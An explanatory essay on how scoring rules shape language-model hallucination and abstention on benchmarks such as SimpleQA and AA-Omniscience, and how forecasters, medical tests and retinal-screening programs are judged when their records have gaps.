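Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without being told how errors would be scored.

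| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction never to abstain. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. Under the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, so most of its original abstentions had been sensible.

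The paper is less convincing on how test scores lead to hallucinations. Developers plausibly choose training methods that raise the scores they publish, but Kalai and colleagues don't trace any actual decision at a company. Three of the four work or used to work at OpenAI, and an explanation that blames tests the whole field uses is more favorable to a developer than one that blames its own choices. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who wrote it, though, and a company can release a model that abstains often and accept the lower accuracy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

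### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. For example, a question can end with a statement that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. This reward leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 3 points for an error. A test can then measure the same model under several rules, and a good model should abstain more often when the rule requires more confidence.

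To see how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices, the researchers tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They asked a model each question twice and had the same model judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the user got the first answer, and otherwise the system abstained. This might work because a model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint of the work, describes a model that was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

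In February 2026 they ran this consistency check on four leading models of the time, using SimpleQA questions with no scoring rule included. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
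| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But the researchers used a different method at zero, where abstaining is pointless. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

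The experiment also showed how well the models followed the rule without any check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the average points per question for penalties of 3 and 9 from the original paper's extended data.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
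| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, every model would have done better by never answering, though most of their answers could still have been right. At a penalty of 9, each error cancels nine correct answers, so Gemini's −1.50 is consistent with errors on between 17% and 25% of the questions. But a model that was given the penalty and could estimate its chance of being right would have avoided most of those errors.

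In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model that scores well on such a test may not do as well in ordinary use.

### An offer to abstain and a threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be applying the threshold or only reacting to the mention of abstention. Moon designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Moon mainly tested 12 versions of open language models, which anyone can download: three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. These have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Moon ran some of the tests on other open models with up to 32 billion. All are much weaker than the leading commercial models.

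Each model answered 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule attached. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate for the 12 versions.

| Stated threshold | Rule alone | Rule plus the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
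| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention should have risen in both cases, or at least not fallen.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a short reply lowered the rate to 9%, and an instruction to admit ignorance, with no threshold, gave 55%.

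Abstention had almost no room to rise from 93%, so Moon also looked at four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. The extra line also suppressed many useful answers. For the 12 versions on average, a better method could answer 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and get 71% of those right. OLMo 3's final version may have been right to abstain so often, since it declined 483 of the 500 questions at that threshold and got only 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer them.

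The decisions on single questions are harder to justify, because a model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%. With the rule alone, each version did this on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances of being right, or that the decisions might be partly random, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake in applying the rule.

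To test whether the models could apply a threshold when they did not have to estimate their own chance of being right, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. A model told "80%" should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some versions' decisions also depended on their own assessment of the answer, which would lower the figure. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on real questions with the "I abstain" line, a higher threshold raised their abstention by only about 3 points.

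On a sample of SimpleQA questions, the final versions of Moon's four main models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, as the commercial models did. None of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold, though most of the commercial models did. Moon's results therefore can't show that leading models ignore thresholds, but they do show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model follows one. A tester can easily check whether a model follows a threshold by changing only the number in the instructions.

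### Putting the threshold outside the model

Chow's rule needs a probability and a comparison. If a language model is bad at the comparison, a line of code can do it instead. Moon tried this approach.

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and store its answer.
2. In a new chat, show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "true".
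3. Use questions with known answers to convert that figure into a real chance of being right. If answers with a figure of 95% are right only 60% of the time, 95% becomes 60%.
4. Show the user the answer only if the converted figure is above the threshold.

The table compares this with the "I abstain" line. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and an abstention scores the threshold. The last column gives the gain over abstaining on everything.

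| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 50% | Outside threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 75% | Outside threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 90% | Outside threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

Raising the outside threshold can't increase coverage, because the code makes the same comparison every time. The gain was clear only at 50%, where all 12 versions improved. At 75% the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% both were within 0.01 of abstaining on everything.

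Step 3, the conversion, is essential. Without it, the method scored 0.650 at a threshold of 75%, while a program that never answered would have scored 0.750. The conversion also needs enough questions with known answers. For the final version of OLMo 3, at the same threshold, the method did slightly worse than never answering when it had 100 such questions, and slightly better when it had 200.

The conversion can fail on questions unlike those it was fitted to. Moon used questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and things. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and did worse than never answering. It also scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still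 beat the line by 0.104 at a threshold of 50%. Presumably a figure of 95% meant a higher chance of being right on the quiz questions than on the obscure ones. A company that tunes a chatbot's threshold on common questions could get too many wrong answers when customers ask unusual ones, and might not notice the problem from coverage alone.

### Training a model to abstain

Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself, answering only when its converted figure was high enough. The training examples included thresholds of 50% and 90%, at which the trained model answered 31% and 0% of questions. At 30%, which was not in the training examples, it answered only 17%, although it should have answered more than at 50%. Training on four thresholds largely corrected the order. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

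But both trained models had a worse defect. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at the 75% threshold rose to about 93%, up from 1% for the model trained on two thresholds. Asking for a short reply doesn't change whether a model knows the answer, so these abstentions didn't come from a working mechanism for recognizing what it doesn't know.

Other researchers have had more success training models to abstain, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked where that success comes from in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that it used to get wrong. It still gets 16 of its 70 answers wrong, a selective error of 23%. If the training also taught it the right answers to 5 of those 16 questions, its selective error would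 be 16%, but the further improvement would come from better answers, not better judgement about when to abstain.

They applied this breakdown to TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They compared it with a model that lacked this training but had its answers withheld when a measure of confidence fell below a threshold, set so that both models answered the same share of questions. When the measure used the probabilities of the model's own words, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When it used several sampled answers and how far they differed in meaning, 85% were wrong. The figure for TruthRL was 84%. The training was therefore no better than a good outside check at picking out wrong answers, and its remaining advantage came from giving more correct ones.

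This suggested a simpler method, which is to train the model only to answer correctly and then use an outside threshold to decide when it should abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Their best version used a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. At the same coverage, its selective error was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

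The win isn't decisive, because the whole advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons step by step before answering. For the other two models, the recipe was slightly worse than TruthRL on average. The stronger argument for the recipe is that a user can change an outside threshold at any time. Retraining with TruthRL using three different rewards for abstaining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. A hospital and a quiz app could therefore share one model and set different outside thresholds, but with TruthRL they might get nearly the same abstention rate whatever reward they chose.

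### What a hallucination rate leaves out

Leading models have changed a great deal since Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and reports three main figures for each model.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).
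- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones equally and gives nothing for abstaining, so it corresponds to L = 1.

A different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

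The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. The denominator leaves out every correct answer, so a rate of 11% doesn't mean that 11% of the model's answers are wrong. Four imaginary models, each asked 100 questions, show how the rate works.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Selective error | Net score |
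|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0/100 = 0% | Undefined | 0 |
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10/40 = 25% | 14% | 50 |
| Cautious, after learning 20 more facts | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | 11% | 70 |
| Never abstains | 99 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 100% | 1% | 98 |

The model that abstains on everything has a hallucination rate of 0%, while the one that gets 99 questions right has the worst possible rate. The cautious model's rate doubles when it answers 20 more questions correctly, even though it makes no more errors. A developer could lower the rate to 0% by making the model abstain on every question.

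Claude Fable 5.1's published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it got about 22% of questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 36%.

| Points per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
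| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Claude is better for someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer, such as a person who will check every answer anyway, but Gemini is better once the penalty for an error exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer. Gemini still scores above zero at a penalty of 9, which none of the four models in the earlier experiment did. The two experiments used different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but Gemini's result shows that a leading model can now abstain on most of the questions it can't answer.

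### Questions that nobody can answer

All the questions so far had correct answers, even if the models didn't know them. AbstentionBench tested 20 models in 2025 on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing context or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models abstain 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most.

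One plausible reason is that developers usually train reasoning on problems that have solutions and reward the model for reaching them. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for abstaining. A carefully written instruction raised abstention, but Moon's results are a reason to check whether such an instruction makes a model decline the right questions or just more questions. The models in AbstentionBench are now more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

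A model can also fail on a question of this kind when its reply fills a single field in a database. Suppose a travel company uses a language model to copy each hotel's name, price and number of rooms from the hotel's website. One website doesn't mention the number of rooms, so the correct value is null. If the company's format requires a whole number, the model has to invent one, and an invented 40 looks just like a real entry. Allowing null lets the model abstain but doesn't ensure that it will.

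The answer should be on the page, so it is easy to check without the model. The company's program can search the page for "40" and replace the value with null if it isn't there. This search will wrongly reject the answer if the page says "forty rooms", and wrongly accept it if the only 40 on the page refers to parking spaces. But it doesn't rely on the model's evaluation of its own answer, and the company can measure the search's error rate by checking a few hundred pages by hand.

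## How to judge a forecaster whose record has gaps

Anyone who compares forecasters has to decide how to handle questions that one of them did not answer. The simplest approach is to treat a missing forecast on a yes/no question as a forecast of 50%, because somebody who knows nothing about the question seems to have no reason to favour either answer.

### Whether "no forecast" means 50%

One argument for filling the gaps is that a forecaster can always give a number. Any well-posed yes/no question belongs to a group of similar questions, and the base rate, the share of that group with the answer "yes", is a reasonable forecast for someone who knows nothing else. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026.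 They instructed the model to rely on general background knowledge, admit the limitation and widen its uncertainty if it had too little information, and did not give it the option of abstaining.

However, this argument supports using the base rate rather than 50%. The answer was "yes" for only 28.5% of the 965 test questions. The share was 27% in the training questions, so a forecaster could have learned in advance that "no" was the better guess.

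The argument also requires a well-posed question. Turtel and colleagues excluded questions that they could not resolve unambiguously, and in their question about a ceasefire, only a written agreement signed by representatives of both governments counted. People who use forecasting programs are rarely this careful. If a hospital asks a program how likely a patient is to recover from an operation that was cancelled, there will be no outcome to show whether 50% was a better forecast than 10%.

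Even a well-posed question can have several base rates. On 3 December 2025, the forecast date for the ceasefire question, some officials were reporting that only minor details of a peace deal remained. A forecaster could look at every three-month period of every long war, or only at periods when negotiators said they were close to a deal. The first group might give 3% and the second 30%, and the question doesn't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The forecaster can pick a number, but it may depend more on the choice of group than on evidence about this war.

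Filling a gap with 50% can also harm the user. Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard for $1,000 to prevent a frost from destroying $5,000 of fruit. Heating pays if the chance of frost is above 20%. If the program has no forecast and displays 50%, the grower heats. If it displays "no forecast", the grower can check old records, find that frost came on 1 in 20 such nights, and leave the heaters off, for an expected loss of $250 instead of $1,000. Like the default values in the hospital example, the 50% hides the gap, so the grower doesn't know to use a better fallback.

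### Two forecasts of 50%

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. If we know an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the chance of drawing white is 50%. If we don't know the proportions and have no reason to expect one colour more than the other, the chance is still 50%, but the evidence has less weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

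In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley proposed reporting a range instead. For a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is white, the lower end of the range is the most the forecaster would pay to buy it, and the upper end is the least the forecaster would accept to sell it. The forecaster declines to trade at prices in between, so Walley's theory allows abstention.

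Walley later gave a formula for the range. If n of N draws were white, the range runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), where s controls how cautious the forecaster is. Setting s = 2 is equivalent to adding two imaginary draws of unspecified colour. Laplace smoothing, which gave the yellow square a probability, also adds two imaginary draws when there are two colours, but makes one white and the other black.

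| Evidence | Laplace smoothing | Walley's range, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No draws | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 5 white in 10 draws | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| 500 white in 1,000 draws | 50% | 49.9% to 50.1% |

The main objection to ranges is that people have to act. The grower must either heat the orchard or not, and a range of 5% to 60% doesn't determine which, because it includes the 20% threshold. A forecaster who believes in single probabilities can reply to Walley that the grower's choice will reveal a probability anyway. This is a good reply if the grower has to decide immediately. But if there is time to check the records or call a neighbour with a thermometer, the width of the range, unlike a single figure of 50%, helps the grower decide whether that is worth the trouble.

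A missing forecast is different from a forecast of 50%. Scorers may still treat the two alike, because most scoring rules need a single number, but they should defend this choice as a convention.

### The Brier score

The most common score for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score. If f is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is (f − o)². A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

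If the real chance of the event is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so a forecaster can get a good average by answering easy questions.

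The second term also makes 0.25 too easy to beat on many sets of questions. On Turtel and colleagues' test questions, always forecasting 27% would have scored 0.204. Their model scored 0.186 before training, which is 0.064 better than always forecasting 50% but only 0.018 better than always forecasting 27%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older language models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than always forecasting 50% but worse than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate.

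### Two forecasters and 20 gaps

Suppose forecaster A answers 100 questions and averages 0.16, with 0.11 on 80 of them and 0.36 on the other 20. Forecaster B averages 0.12 on the same 80 and skips the 20. Which forecaster ranks higher depends on how the scorer treats the skipped questions.

| Treatment of B's 20 gaps | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them and average what each forecaster answered | 0.160 | 0.120 | B |
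| Fill them with 50%, which scores 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.146 | B |
| Fill them with A's average on those questions, 0.36 | 0.160 | 0.168 | A |
| Fill them with the worst possible score, 1 | 0.160 | 0.296 | A |
| Score both forecasters only on the 80 shared questions | 0.110 | 0.120 | A |

For example, filling each gap with a 50% forecast gives B a score of (80 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.146. B leads over all 100 questions whenever the average score filled in for the 20 unanswered ones is below 0.32, so the dispute is about whether B would have scored below 0.32 on them.

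A scored 0.36 on those questions, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. A forecaster who was 90% sure every time but right only 56% of the time would score about 0.36. B skipped questions on which a confident forecast was a mistake.

A user who needs forecasts only for questions like the 80 should choose A. A user who has to act on all 100, and has no better forecast than 50% for B's gaps, should choose B over A but would do best to use both. Taking A's forecasts on the 80 and 50% on the 20 gives (80 × 0.11 + 20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.138, a better score than either forecaster gets alone. B's gaps are useful because they mark the questions on which A is unreliable. The user should check that this pattern holds on new questions before relying on it.

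The treatment of gaps also affects which questions forecasters choose to answer. If the scorer drops gaps, a well-calibrated forecaster can expect a score under 0.05 without unusual skill by answering only when the chance is below 5% or above 95%. If the scorer fills gaps with 50%, this no longer works. Each gap then scores 0.25, and a well-calibrated forecaster who answers with probability p expects to score p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Skipping then helps only overconfident forecasters such as A. If the scorer gives gaps the worst possible score, a program that has crashed or received a meaningless question does much better by printing 50% than by reporting the problem. The record then has no visible gaps, and the user can no longer tell which forecasts were real.

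### What benchmarks do with missing forecasts

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a continuing test of AI forecasters, requires a forecast on every question. It treats a missing forecast as an error by the model and fills it in. On dataset questions, which come from regularly updated statistics such as the number of protests in a country, it fills in 50%. On market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it fills in the crowd's forecast on the day the forecasts were due. Karger, Bastani and colleagues report that the top models answered every question, so the rule did not affect them.

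*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark, reports that a model must also answer 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard. This limits the effect of the 50% fill. A model that averaged 0.10 on its answers and skipped 5% of the dataset questions would finish at 0.1075. That difference of 0.0075 is smaller than the 0.020 gap between the best language model and the best human forecasters on ForecastBench in late 2025.

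Filling market questions with the crowd's forecast is much more generous. Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price they had been given, and that none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most forecasters would therefore gain by leaving market questions blank. The fill also uses better information than they had, because the price in their instructions was ten days older. On questions where both prices were known, the price on the due date scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may seem too generous, but they did not want to favor forecasters who simply copied prices from the market websites. The minimum coverage keeps anyone from exploiting the rule on a large scale.

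Other benchmarks fill gaps without a crowd forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for every option, so a question with ten possible answers gets 10% for each. It also flags any model with more than 5% unusable forecasts, which warns readers that part of the model's score comes from the fill. *OracleProto* (2026) records whether an answer was valid separately from whether it was right. But it uses the same symbol, ⊥, for missing answers, refusals, badly formatted answers and answers not on the list, so a reader can't tell from the symbol whether the model needs repair.

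Gaps matter in training as well as in testing. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model with five different scoring rules and gave every invalid output a fixed penalty:

| Scoring rule used in training | Score for an invalid output | Missing forecasts in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −1 | 0.00% |
| Logarithmic | −8 | 0.00% |
| Spherical | 0 | 0.02% |
| Beta(2,8) | −1 | 0.00% |
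| Beta(8,8) | −1 | 0.27% |

Higher scores are better in training, so they used the negative of the Brier score. They set each penalty to be at least as bad as the worst valid forecast's score. The logarithmic score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. They limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst valid logarithmic score was about −6.9.

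The model made eight attempts at each question, and training strengthened the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. If seven valid forecasts score −0.16 and one invalid output scores −1, the average is −0.265. The invalid output is then 0.735 below average and each valid forecast is 0.105 above it, so the model learns to produce a number.

The low rates in the table are weak evidence that the penalties worked, because the untrained model also left out only 0.02% of its forecasts. But gaps this rare had almost no effect on the comparison. The highest rate, 0.27%, is about 13 forecasts out of 4,825. Giving all 13 the worst possible Brier score would raise that model's average only from 0.173 to about 0.175.

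Under a fixed penalty, an abstention on a meaningless question scores the same as a garbled reply. This did no harm here because Turtel and colleagues had removed such questions. But a hospital that trained a program this way should expect it to give a probability even for the cancelled operation.

### Scoring only the shared questions

Comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered avoids inventing scores, but it can leave few questions to compare. If 11 models each answer 90% of the questions and their gaps are unrelated, all 11 will have answered only about 31% of them. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how the training of other AI models would go. In one of their sets, 211 of the 232 training runs had a valid forecast from every model in the first group tested, so the loss was small. The researchers scored each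 model on its own valid answers.

Comparing two forecasters at a time is easier. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues averaged the difference in Brier scores over the questions both had answered. A model with many gaps therefore did not reduce the number of questions used to compare two others.

A small example from epidemiology shows how much these choices matter. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the R package scoringutils, compares four models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe. One, UMass-MechBayes, forecast only deaths. The guide uses a score for ranges instead of the Brier score. Lower is still better, but the score grows with the size of the numbers being forecast, and there were far more cases than deaths.

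| Treatment of gaps | Ensemble | EpiNow2 | Baseline | UMass | Rank of UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever each model submitted | 8,993 | 10,827 | 14,321 | 53 | 1st |
| Keep only shared targets | 41 | 67 | 159 | 50 | 2nd |
| Fill with the average score of the other models | 8,993 | 10,450 | 14,321 | 11,236 | 3rd |
| Fill with the baseline model's score | 8,993 | 10,453 | 14,321 | 14,268 | 3rd |
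| Fill with the worst score of any model | 8,993 | 10,453 | 14,321 | 15,390 | 4th |

UMass moves from first to last, although its forecasts are the same in every row. Its first place is meaningless because it comes from comparing forecasts of deaths with forecasts of cases. Ranking it last is unfair because its designers never meant it to forecast cases. A health agency that wants forecasts of deaths should use the second row, where UMass comes close to the ensemble. An agency that also needs forecasts of cases would have to get them from another model, and the row with the baseline's scores estimates the result if that model is the baseline.

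Another approach is to treat a gap as average performance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), on human forecasting tournaments, multiplies a forecaster's normalised score by the share of questions they attempted. Someone who attempts 80% of the questions and scores half a point better than average on them gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. Someone who scores half a point worse gets −0.4 instead of −0.5, so skipping questions helps weak forecasters and hurts strong ones.

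### Adjusting for difficulty

Sometimes two forecasters have answered none of the same questions. ForecastBench's human experts are superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who last made forecasts for it in July 2024. Many of the AI models came later and answered only later questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that plain Brier scores cannot fairly compare forecasters who answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question.

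For market questions, the main leaderboard adjusts a forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the market's. On the 57 market questions resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. For dataset questions, which have no market, a statistical model jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. If A and B were the only forecasters, this method would put A ahead by 0.01, because only the 80 shared questions provide information about how they compare.

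In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also warned that the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. New forecasts on shared questions address this problem better than any adjustment, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

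The adjustment is fair only if a harder question worsens everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's score on a question was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives the average forecaster an unearned bonus of about 0.033 for attempting the harder question. This changed the superforecasters' comparison by only about 0.0006, because they had answered relatively few questions on which the market was nearly certain and relatively many on which it was moderately sure, and the two differences almost cancelled out.

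No such adjustment can correct for questions that are particularly hard for one forecaster. If B skips election questions because B knows nothing about politics, while everyone else finds them easy, the adjustment treats them as easy questions that B happened to skip.

### Whether the gaps are random

Some gaps are close to random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, had only 1,152 usable forecasts on questions resolved from mid-2025 onwards, while most of the others had 1,502, because the researchers' program could not read the rest. The model had usable forecasts for between 71% and 82% of the questions in each of the nine categories, which suggests that it did not fail mainly on hard topics. The questions with usable forecasts also had nearly the same base-rate score as the full set, 0.217 compared with 0.216. Leaving out the missing forecasts therefore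 probably did little harm, although the model could still have failed on the hardest questions within each category.

The date of a forecast can also create a bias. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) points out that an event that is very uncertain a week ahead may be almost settled a few hours ahead. Ye and colleagues asked 12 models to forecast the same events at several dates. With access to news, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (These scores are higher than those above because most questions had more than two options.) A program that missed the early dates because it was offline will therefore look better than one that answered throughout. To avoid this, a scorer has to compare forecasts made on the same date.

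When a medical test gives no result, that can be evidence about the patient. A common prenatal test looks for extra chromosomes, such as the one that causes Down's syndrome, by analysing placental DNA in the mother's blood. If there is too little of this DNA, the laboratory may report a "no-call". Some abnormalities lead to a small placenta that releases less DNA, which makes a no-call more likely.

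In *Cell-free DNA Analysis for Noninvasive Examination of Trisomy*, Norton, Jacobsson and colleagues (2015) found that 13 of the 488 women whose tests gave no result (2.7%) had a pregnancy with a chromosomal abnormality, compared with about 0.4% of all the women in the study. Assigning the base rate to women with no result would therefore understate their risk by a factor of about six. A missing result is weaker evidence of an abnormality if the mother is heavy, because heavier women tend to have a smaller share of placental DNA in their blood even in healthy pregnancies.

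Excluding the no-calls also made the test look slightly better than it was. It detected all 38 cases of Down's syndrome among women with a result, but another 3 cases were among the no-calls. If a no-call counts as a miss, the test found 38 of 41 cases, or 93%. Doctors can find all 41 if they offer a diagnostic test to every woman with a no-call and all of them accept, but they then have to follow up 488 more women. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends counselling, a detailed ultrasound scan and the offer of diagnostic testing after a no-call.

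### Photographs that a program cannot grade

Programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina have a similar problem, because some photographs are too blurred to grade. Cataracts blur the picture and are more common in older people and people with diabetes, so patients without a usable photograph may be more likely than others to need an eye doctor.

IDx-DR was the first program that American regulators allowed to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a doctor. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported its gaps separately from its accuracy. The program gave a result for 819 of the 852 people whom experts had been able to grade, or 96.1%. Of those 819 people, 198 had the disease, and the program detected it in 173 of them, or 87%.

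If the other 33 people had the disease at the same rate as everyone else, about 8 of them were ill, and counting those 8 as missed lowers the detection rate to 84%. If all 33 were ill, it falls to 75%. But a clinic doesn't miss these patients if it sends everyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist and they go.

Coverage was much lower when Google tried a similar program in clinics in Thailand. It rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, in the first six months, according to Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Some nurses had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, so the rejections partly reflected conditions in the clinic rather than the patient's eyes. A rejected image could send someone with healthy eyes to a specialist.

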